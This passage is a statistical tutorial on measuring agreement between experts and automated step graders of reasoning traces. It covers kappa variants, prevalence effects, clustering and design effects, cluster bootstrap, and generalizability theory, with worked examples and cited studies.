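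Both camps accept the arithmetic. Part of the dispute is about Gwet's assumption that a rater who isn't guessing is correct, which means that two raters can disagree only if at least one of them guessed. The assumption is doubtful for reasoning steps, because two experts who apply different standards can disagree while both are quite certain, and an estimate of how often they guess doesn't account for that disagreement.

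When a grader's task is to find wrong steps, the defenders of kappa have the better argument, because a measure that gives 0.89 to a grader that approves everything can't be the main evidence that a grader works. But the critics are right that kappa depends on the set of steps as well as the grader, so if two graders score 0.56 and 0.30 on different benchmarks, the first isn't necessarily better. Kappa is also imprecise when errors are few, because it then depends heavily on a handful of steps.

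*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (De Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes agreement, which is absolute, from reliability, which relates disagreement to how much the cases vary. In an example based on a study of joint damage, two rheumatologists agree on 38 of 46 sets of X-rays under each of two procedures. Kappa is 0.45 under the first and 0.63 under the second, because the damage seems to progress in 80% of patients in the first case and 37% in the second. Because a doctor with one patient wants to know whether a colleague would reach the same diagnosis, De Vet and colleagues recommend specific agreement for each label. They consider the full table of four counts even more informative.

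Specific agreement also changes with prevalence, as the earlier table shows, but readers can interpret it directly as the chance that a second rater would confirm a verdict. If a study of step graders publishes the four counts along with kappa and specific agreement on wrong steps, readers can calculate any other measure from the counts.

### More raters, missing labels and ordered labels

Cohen's kappa compares two raters who label the same steps. Several related coefficients cover other designs, and Moss (2024), in *Measures of Agreement with Multiple Raters*, shows that most of them have the same form:

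coefficient = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

They differ in how they count disagreement and how they calculate the chance term.

Fleiss' kappa handles three or more raters by counting the pairs of raters who agree. If two of three experts call a step wrong, one of the three possible pairs agrees on it. Suppose three experts label 100 steps. All three call 85 steps right and 5 wrong, one expert alone calls 6 steps wrong, and two experts call the other 4 wrong. The average agreement between pairs is (90 + 10/3) / 100 = 0.933. The experts used the label "wrong" 29 times out of 300, or 9.7%, so chance agreement is 0.097² + 0.903² = 0.825, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.62.

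Fleiss' kappa pools the label frequencies of all raters, so it suits studies in which different people label different steps. Conger's kappa keeps each rater's frequencies separate, so it is better suited to studies in which the same experts label every step. The two values are usually close unless some experts are much stricter than others.

Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels. It uses every pair of labels a step has and ignores steps with only one label. A study can therefore report alpha even if a second person labels only a fifth of the traces, although the result describes only that fifth. With many steps and no missing labels, alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa.

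*Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), a study of multi-step reasoning questions, reports alpha for labels of why a step failed. Annotators agreed on 82.0% of 910 steps, and alpha was 0.754. These figures imply a chance agreement of only about 27%, which happens when raters spread their labels over several categories. High chance agreement is mainly a problem when one label dominates.

For ordered labels, weighted kappa gives more weight to disagreements between labels that are further apart. AgentProcessBench, for example, uses the labels −1 (harmful), 0 (neutral) and +1 (helpful). A disagreement between −1 and 0 counts half as much as one between −1 and +1 with linear weights, and a quarter as much with quadratic weights.

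Suppose that two raters each label 15% of 100 steps harmful, 25% neutral and 60% helpful. They disagree on 20 steps, and in 18 of these the labels are adjacent. Unweighted kappa is 0.64, linear weighted kappa is 0.70 and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.76. The choice of weights alone can raise the coefficient by 0.12, so researchers should choose them before they see the data. Both weighted versions also treat neutral as halfway between harmful and helpful, which is wrong if raters use it for steps they don't understand.

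None of these variants removes the effect of prevalence. When nearly all steps are correct, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha fall just as Cohen's kappa does.

### When raters list only the errors they find

Sometimes experts read a whole trace and write down the errors they notice, without a verdict on each step. The study then has a, b and c, but no count of the places where both experts saw nothing wrong. Radiologists have the same problem when they list the lesions in a scan. Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues (2017), in *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*, solve it by assuming that the number of such places is very large. Cohen's kappa for two labels can be written as

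κ = 2(ad − bc) / [(b + c)N + 2(ad − bc)]

As d grows, the terms that contain d outweigh all others, d cancels, and kappa approaches

2a / (2a + b + c)

This free-response kappa has the same formula as specific agreement on wrong steps. In the invented study it is 0.60, slightly above the ordinary kappa of 0.56. If the same traces contained another 18,000 steps that both raters accepted, raw agreement would rise from 92% to 99.2%, but ordinary kappa would rise only from 0.56 to 0.596. Cutting correct passages into smaller steps would have a similar effect, which is another reason to prefer a measure that leaves out the steps both raters accept.

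Carpentier and colleagues tested the free-response kappa on full-body scans of 84 children. One radiologist reported 230 lesions and another reported 192, with 173 lesions appearing in both reports. The free-response kappa was 2 × 173 / (230 + 192) = 0.82. The ordinary kappa would have been −0.13 assuming no sites that both radiologists considered healthy. Assuming 95 possible sites per child, it would have been 0.815, almost the same as the free-response kappa.

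They also measured agreement on a simpler question, whether each child had any lesion. Kappa rose to 0.92, because two radiologists who found different lesions in the same child now counted as agreeing. Labels for whole traces can hide disagreement in the same way. In *BAIT* (2026), annotators marked passages in news articles that might trigger cognitive biases. For hindsight bias, kappa on whether an article contained a trigger was 0.63, the highest of the nine categories, but specific agreement on which words contained it was 0.33, the lowest.

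The free-response approach has two weaknesses for reasoning traces. First, someone has to decide which entries refer to the same error. If one expert writes "sign error in line 3" and another writes "wrong value of x in line 4", they may have found the same mistake or two different ones, and the decision affects all three counts. In the scan study, a third radiologist did the matching, and a study of traces needs a written rule for it. Second, the approach assumes a very large number of possible errors, which is false for short traces. For a five-step solution, researchers can ask for a verdict on each step and use ordinary kappa.

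### Verbal bands for kappa

Researchers often describe kappa values using a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch published in 1977. On this scale, values of zero and below are "poor", those above zero and up to 0.20 are "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out that Landis and Koch acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary, though they still recommended them as a guideline.

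Labels such as "fair" and "moderate" aren't comparable between studies, because kappa depends on how common errors are. The invented grader's agreement would be "fair" if 2% of steps were wrong, "moderate" at 10% and "substantial" at 25%, even though its hit rate and false-alarm rate stayed the same. On the same scale, agreement between Kraemer's two diagnoses with 95% accuracy would be only "moderate" for a disease that affects 5% of people.

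Similar raw agreement can also produce kappas with different verbal labels. In *MedPRMBench*, two physicians agreed on 84.7% of 5,763 step labels, with a kappa of 0.691, which is "substantial". *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 language models as judges of chatbot answers. On one benchmark, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 84.9% of the labels, with a kappa of 0.511, which is only "moderate". The kappas differ because chance agreement, calculated from these figures, is about 51% for the physicians and 69% for the judge.

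Applying the bands to other coefficients is even worse. Ríos-García and colleagues call their PABAK of 0.853 "substantial", but on this scale it would be "almost perfect" and their kappa of 0.067 would be "slight". Vach and Gerke argue that nobody should use the bands for AC1, because it is usually higher than kappa, often much higher. In the invented study, a grader that approved every step would have an AC1 of 0.89, which counts as "almost perfect".

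## Why a thousand steps are not a thousand observations

For the 92% agreement in the invented study, the textbook formula gives a 95% margin of error of ±1.2 percentage points. This formula assumes that agreement on one step has no bearing on agreement on another, as do the intervals Moss derives for kappa and related measures. In practice, disagreements cluster within traces and questions, so 2,000 steps contain less information than 2,000 independent judgments would. The clustering doesn't change the 92%, but it makes the calculated margin of error too small.

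### Where runs of disagreement come from

An expert who misunderstands a definition in step 2 of a trace will probably misjudge every later step that uses it, and a grader can do the same. If one rater accepts an early error and the other rejects it, they will also disagree about every step built on it. Some questions are hard enough to confuse every rater, which leads to disagreements in all the traces that answer them.

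Raters often agree that a trace goes wrong without agreeing where. In the pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), six annotators independently scored 18 traces on six hard physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% allowing a difference of one step.

When two experts disagree about where the first error in a trace occurs, the labelling rule for later steps determines how many times that disagreement is counted. Suppose one expert puts the first error of a ten-step trace at step 3 and another puts it at step 7. If each records only the position, they disagree once. If they mark every step from the first error onward as wrong, they disagree on steps 3 to 6, so one difference of opinion produces four disagreements.

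*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses a cumulative form of this rule. Each label covers the trace up to a given step and is "wrong" if that part contains any error. The labels can change only once per trace, so ten labels give no more information than the position of the first error.

Pandit and colleagues' strict rule is slightly looser, because a later step that starts afresh can still be right. The benchmark's prompt, which *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reprints, gives graders the same rule. A grader that wrongly rejects step 3 should therefore also reject the steps that build on it.

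Some rules allow a run of incorrect steps to end. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, count a step as correct again if it fixes the mistake or begins a new, error-free approach. They found that existing graders often handle such repairs badly. One grader recognised 79% of error-free solutions as correct, but only 27% of those that made a mistake and then corrected it. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, marks a later step wrong only if it relies on the earlier error as a premise. This can shorten the runs, but raters then have to judge what each step depends on, and they may disagree about that too.

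The most drastic solution is to discard every step after the first wrong one, as in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025). This removes the runs that follow an error, but also any evidence of how the grader treats later steps. It doesn't remove disagreements caused by a confusing question.

The within-trace correlation measures how strongly disagreements cluster within traces. It is 0 if disagreement on one step doesn't change the chance of disagreement on another step of the same trace. It is 1 if the raters always agree on all of a trace or none of it. The invented study has 160 disagreements in 200 traces of ten steps, so raw agreement is 92% however the disagreements are distributed. The correlation is about 0 if they fall at random, 0.03 if they come in runs of two in 80 different traces, and 0.28 if they come in runs of four in 40 traces.

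### The design effect

Survey statisticians measure the cost of clustering with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate. With m steps per trace and k traces per question, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)a + m(k − 1)b

Here a is the correlation between steps in the same trace, and b is the correlation between steps in different traces of the same question. Each step shares its trace with m − 1 other steps, each of which adds a to the factor. It also shares its question with m(k − 1) steps in other traces, each of which adds b.

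Suppose that a is 0.20, roughly what runs of three or four disagreements would produce in the invented study, and that b is 0.05. The design effect is then

1 + 9 × 0.20 + 10 × 1 × 0.05 = 3.3

Dividing the number of steps by the design effect gives the effective sample size, so these 2,000 steps are as informative as about 606 independent ones. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of 3.3, which raises it from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points. If the same factor applies to kappa, its margin grows from 0.06 to 0.11, and the interval around 0.56 runs from about 0.44 to 0.67.

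Cutting the same traces into smaller steps hardly helps. With 20 steps per trace, the study would have 4,000 rows. At the same correlations, however, the design effect would rise to 5.8, and the effective sample size would rise only to 690. Smaller steps would probably also resemble their neighbours more, which would reduce the gain further.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to statistics for language model tests, describes standard errors that adjust for clustering as a sliding scale. Each item counts fully if the items in a cluster are unrelated, and the whole cluster counts as one observation if they always give the same result. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), which tests models on industrial maintenance advice, is close to the second case. It has about 45 questions per rule, and a model tends to get all the questions on a rule right or all of them wrong. The correlation between questions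 on the same rule is about 0.90 and the design effect is about 40, which widens the margin on a score of 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 points.

The formula is useful for planning a study, when researchers have to guess a and b. Once they have the labels, they can use methods that account for clustering using the data instead of guesses.

### Resampling whole questions

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the data and measuring how much the result varies between them. The cluster bootstrap draws whole clusters. In the invented study, it works as follows:

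1. Draw 100 questions at random from the 100 in the study, putting each one back after drawing it. Some questions will appear more than once, and about 37 won't appear at all.
2. Keep every step of every question drawn, with the labels from both raters.
3. Calculate raw agreement, kappa and any other measure on this new sample.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

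Each question keeps all its steps, so the new samples preserve the runs within traces and the similarities between traces. *EgoIntent* (2026), which compares people and models on short steps cut from videos, uses this method. Its 320 steps come from 32 videos, so its bootstrap resamples whole videos.

If questions have several traces each, the bootstrap needs to resample whole questions. Resampling traces would treat two answers to one confusing question as unrelated and miss the part of the design effect that depends on b. In the invented study, the design effect would appear to be 2.8 instead of 3.3, and the interval would be 8% too narrow. With eight traces per question, the correct design effect would be 6.3, and the interval would be a third too narrow.

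The right level also depends on where people will use the grader. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, distinguishes classifiers that will be used on texts by new people from those that will be used only on texts by the people already sampled. Similarly, if a grader will only check new answers to the same 100 questions, researchers can keep all the questions and resample traces within each one. But most graders will check answers to new questions, so the interval has to reflect how much questions vary.

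### Why ten questions are too few for a bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap is unreliable with only ten questions, no matter how many steps each contains. Every new sample draws ten questions with replacement from the same ten, so it includes six or seven different questions on average and never a type of question that the study missed.

The intervals are also too short for two purely mathematical reasons. For an average over ten clusters of equal size, the bootstrap variance is on average nine-tenths of what it should be. A variance estimated from ten values is also uncertain, which calls for a multiplier of 2.26 instead of the usual 1.96. Together, these make the interval about 18% too short.

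Anglin simulated a classifier with a true success rate of 90%, tested on about 30 texts per person with a within-person correlation of about 0.1. Intervals that treated the texts as independent contained the true rate only about 65% of the time, instead of 95%. Cluster bootstrap intervals contained it less than 90% of the time with fewer than 20 people, and never reached 95%, even with 50 people.

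Correcting the effective sample size worked better. Anglin multiplies it by (1.96/t)², where t is the larger multiplier for the number of clusters. If the invented study had only ten questions, its 200 steps would have an effective sample size of 61, which the correction would reduce to about 45. The margin on 92% agreement would then be roughly 8 points. In the simulations with 20 people, intervals with this correction contained the true rate 94.7% of the time. Those intervals also used a formula that adds a few imaginary successes and failures, which helps when a rate is close to 100%.

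That formula works for simple proportions. For F1, and so for specific agreement on wrong steps, Anglin recommends a hierarchical bootstrap. This method adds an artificial person with one example of each of the four possible outcomes, then randomly draws people, and then draws texts from each person drawn. With 20 people, its intervals for the success rate also contained the true value 94.7% of the time.

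### A variance formula for kappa

A formula can estimate kappa's variance without thousands of resamples. The formula is harder to derive for kappa than for raw agreement because both the observed agreement, Po, and the chance agreement, Pe, change from sample to sample. Yang and Zhou derived one for clustered data using the delta method, which approximates a complicated formula with a straight line that has the same slope. Vanbelle extended their work to several kappas calculated from the same data.

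The calculation begins with each question's own agreement rate and label frequencies. How these vary from question to question gives the variances of Po and Pe and the covariance between them. The slopes then convert these into a variance for kappa:

var(κ) ≈ s² var(Po) + r² var(Pe) + 2sr cov(Po, Pe)

where s = 1 / (1 − Pe) and r = −(1 − Po) / (1 − Pe)²

In the invented study, s is 5.6 and r is −2.5, so kappa rises by 0.056 for each extra percentage point of observed agreement and falls by 0.025 for each extra point of chance agreement. If only 2% of steps were wrong and the grader's hit rate and false-alarm rate stayed the same, s would be about 14. This is one reason kappa is imprecise when errors are rare.

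Yang and Zhou assume that every item in a cluster has the same chance of each combination of verdicts, and that all clusters share one underlying kappa. Both assumptions are reasonable in eye clinics, where the clusters are patients and the items are their two eyes, as in *Handheld Fundus Camera for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, but they are doubtful for reasoning. In Hard2Verify, for example, errors tend to appear after the first few steps, so the first step of a solution is not interchangeable with the sixth. When the assumptions fail, Vanbelle recommends a separate kappa for each subgroup. For reasoning, the subgroups could be early and late steps, or easy and hard questions.

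The delta method and the cluster bootstrap gave similar results in Vanbelle's simulations, but they can differ when labels are missing because the delta method uses only complete cases, while the bootstrap uses all available labels. In a study of 40 swallowing images from 20 patients, this left the delta method with 20 images from 14 patients for one of the measures. The bootstrap also extends easily to measures other than kappa. Vanbelle's software package, multiagree, includes both methods, and *Asymptotic variability of (multilevel) multirater kappa coefficients* (2019) adds formulas for Fleiss' and Conger's kappa, which cover three or more raters.

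In most of Vanbelle's simulations, 20 clusters were enough for a reliable test. But those clusters had only two to four items each, whereas a question with two ten-step traces has 20 steps. Anglin's results are less encouraging, but they used about 30 texts per person and so are probably a better guide for step graders.

### Mild clustering in MedPRMBench

In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng and colleagues report an interval that accounts for clustering, so readers can work out how strong the clustering was. Language models inserted errors into written medical reasoning and proposed labels for the steps. Two physicians then reviewed each of 1,000 chains, the paper's word for traces. Both saw the question, the original and altered reasoning, and the proposed labels, but not each other's responses.

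The physicians' agreement on 5,763 steps was 84.71%, and their kappa was 0.691. A bootstrap that resampled whole chains gave intervals of 83.65% to 85.77% for agreement and 0.669 to 0.713 for kappa.

If the steps were independent, the margin on raw agreement would be

1.96 × √(0.8471 × 0.1529 / 5,763) = 0.0093

or 0.93 percentage points. The published margin is 1.06 points, so the design effect is about (1.06 / 0.93)² = 1.3. The 5,763 steps carry the information of about 4,400 independent ones, and the within-chain correlation is only about 0.06.

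Clustering is mild partly because this comparison has only one chain per question, so the term with b disappears. The chains are also short, averaging 5.8 steps, so even a correlation of 0.20 would give a design effect of just under 2. Another likely reason is that the system checked its proposed error labels against the text it had changed, which ties the labels to particular steps instead of marking everything after the first error as wrong.

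When a physician accepted the proposed labels, the study kept them as that physician's verdicts. Two physicians who both accepted the proposal count as agreeing on every step in the chain, including steps that neither would have labelled that way unprompted. This anchoring could raise the agreement rate, and correcting for clustering cannot remove the effect. The rule should also increase clustering, because it produces whole chains with no disagreement. Since the correlation is nevertheless low, most disagreements probably involved only a step or two of a chain.

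The interval allows for a different sample of chains, but it doesn't show how much agreement would change with different physicians.

### Comparing two graders on the same steps

Researchers often score two graders against the same expert on the same steps. The two kappas are then dependent, because a confusing question tends to lower both, and so does a mistake by the expert. The variance of the difference between them is

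var(κ₁ − κ₂) = var(κ₁) + var(κ₂) − 2 cov(κ₁, κ₂)

The more the two kappas rise and fall together, the more precise the estimate of their difference. Checking whether their separate intervals overlap ignores this covariance.

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), language models and clinicians judged whether 50 responses were appropriate. Kappa against the stricter clinician was 0.55 for Grok (interval 0.30 to 0.77) and 0.26 for GPT-5.5 (interval 0.04 to 0.45). If the two kappas were independent, the interval for their difference of 0.29 would run from about −0.02 to 0.60, which includes zero. If their correlation were 0.5, it would run from about 0.07 to 0.51, which excludes zero. The published figures alone therefore don't settle whether the two models differ in their agreement with the clinician. The paper describes this analysis as exploratory, and choosing to compare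 the best and worst judges after seeing the results also exaggerates the gap.

Vanbelle tests for a difference with Hotelling's T², which can compare several kappas at once. For two graders, this amounts to dividing the difference between their kappas by its standard error and comparing the result with a t distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of clusters minus one. In a cluster bootstrap, researchers instead calculate both kappas on each new sample and record the difference.

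A bootstrap of this kind can reveal a difference even when the separate intervals overlap. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 among human examiners (interval −0.09 to 0.71) and 0.77 among three language models (0.54 to 0.91). The interval for the difference ran from 0.03 to 0.76. But the bootstrap resampled only 15 scored items, so a lower limit this close to zero is weak evidence of a difference.

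Widening the interval by an ordinary design effect is the wrong correction for a comparison made on the same items. *Who Gets Named* (2026) explains why in a study that gave four models the same 120 prompts. Differences between prompts affected all the models and largely cancelled out, so comparisons between the models were more precise than they would have been with separate prompts for each.

The remaining differences can cluster, for example when one grader misreads a whole trace that the other follows. In *DiagnosticIQ*, tests that treated every question as independent gave p-values about a third as large as those from tests that treated each rule as one observation. In the rule-level tests, none of the four closest pairs of leading models differed significantly. The equivalent for a pair of step graders is to measure the difference between them on each question and calculate the uncertainty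 from how much that difference varies between questions.

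## Separating variation between questions, traces, steps and raters

Correcting for clustering shows how precisely a study has measured kappa, but not what kind of agreement it has found. In the invented study, where kappa is 0.56, the expert and the grader might agree well on which traces are bad but poorly on which steps are at fault, or the reverse. Researchers can distinguish these cases with generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963. It divides the variation in labels among its sources, so that they can calculate reliability separately for steps, traces and questions.

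### Basic ideas of generalizability theory

The theory comes from educational testing, so an essay exam is the simplest example. Suppose a group of students all write on the same prompts and the same raters score every essay. The students are the objects of measurement, which the examiners want to tell apart. The prompts and raters are sources of error, or facets, because a student might have scored higher with easier prompts or more lenient raters. The examiners want to know each student's universe score, which is the student's average over all the prompts and raters they would have accepted.

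A G-study estimates how much variance each source contributes. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a course from the National Council on Measurement in Education, uses these variance components as an example:

| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.25 | Some students write better than others |
| Prompt | 0.06 | Some prompts are harder |
| Rater | 0.02 | Some raters are stricter |
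| Student by prompt | 0.15 | Some prompts suit particular students |
| Student by rater | 0.04 | Some raters prefer particular students' writing |
| Prompt by rater | 0.00 | Raters are equally strict on every prompt |
| All three, with random error | 0.12 | Everything else |

Averaging each student's score over three prompts and two raters reduces the student-by-prompt variance to 0.15/3 = 0.05, the student-by-rater variance to 0.04/2 = 0.02 and the last component to 0.12/6 = 0.02. These add up to a relative error of 0.09, which can change how students rank. A hard prompt or a strict rater lowers everyone's score equally, so it doesn't change the ranking but can push students below a pass mark. Including the variance from prompts and raters adds 0.06/3 + 0.02/2 = 0.03, giving an absolute error of 0.12.

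A reliability coefficient is the share of variance that reflects real differences between the students. The coefficient is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.09) = 0.74 for ranking the students and 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.12) = 0.68 for comparing them with a fixed standard.

Both figures treat the prompts and raters as random, meaning sampled from a larger collection. If every future exam will use the same three prompts, the prompts are fixed, and a student's skill with those particular prompts becomes part of what the exam measures. The same scores then give higher coefficients, 0.88 and 0.86, but these support claims only about how students perform on those three prompts.

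*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) uses the theory to compare human raters with language models on writing from an American Chinese-language exam. Earlier studies that the paper reviews found an essay-scoring program about as reliable as human raters for most pupils, but scores for struggling writers needed more tasks or more ratings to be acceptably reliable. A reliability coefficient is an average over a population, so a step grader with an acceptable coefficient could likewise be reliable on algebra but unreliable on geometry.

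### A model for step labels

In an agreement study, the objects of measurement are steps, traces and questions, and the raters are the main source of error. Let Y be 1 if a rater calls a step wrong and 0 if the rater calls it right. When every rater labels every step, the model is

Y = μ + Q + T + S + R + QR + TR + SR

Here μ is the overall share of steps called wrong, 0.10 in the invented study. The other terms raise or lower that share for a particular question (Q), trace within a question (T), step within a trace (S) or rater (R). The last three terms are interactions, which allow a rater to be unusually strict or lenient on a particular question, trace or step.

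The variances of these terms add up to the total variance of the labels. For labels of 0 and 1, this total is μ(1 − μ), or 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. Many different sets of components fit the four counts of the invented study, including this one:

| Component | Variance | Meaning for a step grader |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.005 | Some questions lead to more wrong steps |
| Trace in question | 0.015 | Some answers to a question contain more wrong steps than others |
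| Step in trace | 0.030 | Within a trace, some steps are wrong and others right |
| Rater | 0 | One rater is stricter overall |
| Rater by question | 0.003 | A rater is unusually strict or lenient on one question, perhaps after misreading it |
| Rater by trace | 0.007 | A rater is unusually strict or lenient on one trace, perhaps because of its style |
| Rater by step, with error | 0.030 | Raters judge a particular step differently, or one of them slips |

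The rater component is zero because the expert and the grader both call 10% of steps wrong. Real raters can differ much more. In a hypothetical example from *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025), five obstetricians read the same 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. The most lenient call 6 recordings abnormal and the strictest calls 12.

The variances are easier to picture as probabilities. The next table shows how likely a second label is to be "wrong" when one rater has called a step wrong, depending on who gives the second label and to which step.

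| The other label is for | Given by the other rater | Given by the same rater |
|---|---|---|
| The same step | 60% | – |
| Another step in the same trace | 30% | 40% |
| A step in another trace on the same question | 15% | 18% |
| A step on a different question | 10% | 10% |

Each component is a difference between entries in this table, multiplied by the 10% base rate. For example, the other rater's figure is 30 percentage points lower for another step in the trace than for the same step, so the step component is 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.030. The same rater is more likely than the other rater to reject another step in the trace (40% against 30%), so the rater-by-question and rater-by-trace components add up to 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010.

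The rater-by-trace component differs from the within-trace correlation used for the design effect. Suppose the expert rejects only step 3 of a trace and the grader rejects only step 4. These two disagreements are in the same trace, so they raise the within-trace correlation. But each rater rejected one step, so neither was stricter on the trace, and the example is no evidence of a rater-by-trace effect.

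### Kappa as a ratio of variances

If two raters both call a share p of the N steps wrong, and a is the number of steps that both call wrong, the two parts of kappa simplify to

Po − Pe = 2(a/N − p²) and 1 − Pe = 2p(1 − p)

The factor of 2 cancels, which leaves

κ = (a/N − p²) / [p(1 − p)] = (0.06 − 0.01) / 0.09 = 0.56

Kappa's numerator is the covariance between the two raters' labels on the same step. This covariance is the sum of the question, trace and step components (0.005 + 0.015 + 0.030 = 0.050), which are the variation both raters detect. The denominator is the total variance. Kappa is therefore a reliability coefficient, the share of variance in single labels that reflects differences both raters detect.

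In *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions*, Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues (2024) examine the case where the label frequencies differ. They treat the labels as ordinary numbers and do not divide the items into clusters. If the two raters are a random sample of possible raters, differences in strictness count as error, and the reliability coefficient approaches Cohen's kappa as the number of items grows. If the raters are fixed, differences in strictness do not count as error, and the coefficient equals Maxwell and Pilliner's r11, a less familiar measure.

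Kappa and r11 are often nearly equal. If the grader in the invented study called 300 steps wrong instead of 200, including 140 of the expert's 200, kappa would be 0.500 and r11 would be 0.506. The grader would reject 50% more steps than the expert, yet this difference in strictness would hardly affect kappa, which is another reason to report how often each rater uses each label.

Some researchers define kappa as a variance ratio. *Inter-rater agreement and reliability of the COSMIN Checklist* does so for yes/no judgments of medical articles, dividing the variance between articles by that variance plus error. Each rater scored only three of the 75 articles, so the analysis had to count differences in raters' strictness as part of the error. Vanbelle points out that weighted kappa with quadratic weights is also a reliability coefficient of this kind in large samples, so it can be interpreted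 the same way for ordered labels such as harmful, neutral and helpful.

The variance ratio is also why kappa falls when few steps contain errors. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* explains that the same amount of measurement error produces a lower coefficient when the objects being rated are more alike, as steps are when nearly all of them are correct.

### Reliability at each level

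Kappa adds the question, trace and step components together before comparing them with the error. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2021), in *Interrater Reliability for Multilevel Data*, call this a conflated coefficient, here the pooled coefficient, and propose a separate one for each level. They write the formulas for subjects within clusters, such as pupils within classes. With steps as the subjects, traces as the clusters and k raters whose labels are averaged, the formulas are:

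Steps: σ²(S) / {σ²(S) + [σ²(R) + σ²(SR)] / k}

Traces: σ²(T) / {σ²(T) + [σ²(R) + σ²(TR)] / k}

Pooled: [σ²(S) + σ²(T)] / {σ²(S) + σ²(T) + [σ²(R) + σ²(SR) + σ²(TR)] / k}

Dropping σ²(R) makes each of these a measure of relative rather than absolute agreement. The formula for questions is like the one for traces, and the pooled version then includes the question components too. The table gives the results for a single rater (k = 1) in the invented study. It also includes a second invented grader with the same four counts but a rater-by-trace component of 0.027 and a rater-by-step component of 0.010.

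| Level | Original grader | Second grader |
|---|---|---|
| Steps within a trace | 0.030 / 0.060 = 0.50 | 0.030 / 0.040 = 0.75 |
| Traces within a question | 0.015 / 0.022 = 0.68 | 0.015 / 0.042 = 0.36 |
| Questions | 0.005 / 0.008 = 0.63 | 0.005 / 0.008 = 0.63 |
| Pooled | 0.050 / 0.090 = 0.56 | 0.050 / 0.090 = 0.56 |

Both graders have 92% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.56. But the original grader is better at telling good traces from bad ones, while the second is better at telling good steps from bad ones within a trace.

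When the raters are equally strict, the pooled coefficient is a weighted average of the coefficients for questions, traces and steps, with each level weighted by its share of the total variance. For the original grader, steps get 67% of the weight, traces 24% and questions 9%. The pooled value can therefore be fairly high even when reliability is poor at a level that contributes little variance.

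Ten Hove and colleagues conclude that researchers with multilevel data should avoid the pooled coefficient, because it is a biased estimate of reliability at any one level whenever the clusters differ and reliability varies between levels. Their example uses 280 drawings by the pupils of 35 teachers. Three of eight raters judged how much emotional distance from the teacher each drawing showed. For absolute agreement on the average of three ratings, the pooled coefficient was 0.87, compared with 0.85 for pupils and 0.71 for teachers. For relative agreement, it was 0.91, compared with 0.91 for pupils and 0.96 for teachers. The pooled coefficient was therefore close to the values for pupils, but for teachers it was too high for absolute agreement and too low for relative agreement.

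The pooled coefficient suits the task of removing wrong steps from a large mixed collection. Any difference between steps is useful there, including whether they come from bad traces or hard questions. Most uses of step graders involve more specific tasks.

### Which level matters for which use

A grader needs step-level reliability to locate an error. The candidate steps all belong to the same trace, so knowing that the trace is poor or the question is hard doesn't help. The original grader's step-level reliability is 0.50, slightly lower than its kappa.

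Choosing the best of several answers to one question requires reliability at the level of traces. The 0.68 in the table refers to a trace's underlying tendency to contain errors, as if it had unlimited steps. A user usually cares about the ten steps that are actually there. The differences between those steps then count as real, and both step-level components shrink by a factor of ten:

(0.015 + 0.030/10) / (0.015 + 0.030/10 + 0.007 + 0.030/10) = 0.64

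Ranking questions by difficulty, for instance to choose training problems, depends on the question level. Here the 0.63 is misleading on its own, because it counts only errors made by raters. Ten Hove and colleagues distinguish such measurement error from sampling error, which arises because a study observes only some members of each cluster. A language model that answered the same question again would produce different traces. With two traces of ten steps and one rater, the sources of error are:

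- traces: 0.015/2 = 0.0075
- steps: 0.030/20 = 0.0015
- rater by question: 0.003
- rater by trace: 0.007/2 = 0.0035
- rater by step: 0.030/20 = 0.0015

These add up to 0.017, so the reliability of the ranking is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.017) = 0.23. It is low mostly because two traces are too few to measure a question well, which a better grader wouldn't fix. A D-study uses the same components to calculate how many traces and raters would be enough.

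### From steps to whole traces

Many users want to know whether a trace contains any error at all, and agreement on steps doesn't answer that. If the expert is right throughout, the grader in the invented study wrongly rejects 80 of 1,800 correct steps, a false-alarm rate of 4.4%. Suppose that this rate also applies to flawless traces and that false alarms are independent of one another. The chance that all ten steps of a flawless trace pass is

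(1 − 80/1,800)¹⁰ = 0.635

The grader therefore flags about 37% of flawless traces, even though it passes more than 95% of correct steps. If the traces had 100 steps each, it would flag 99% of the flawless ones.

The same per-step false-alarm rate can affect very different shares of flawless traces, and the share is smaller when false alarms cluster. A flawless ten-step trace receives 0.44 false alarms on average. If these always came in runs of four, only 11% of flawless traces would contain any. If the grader always rejected either every step of a flawless trace or none, only 4.4% would.

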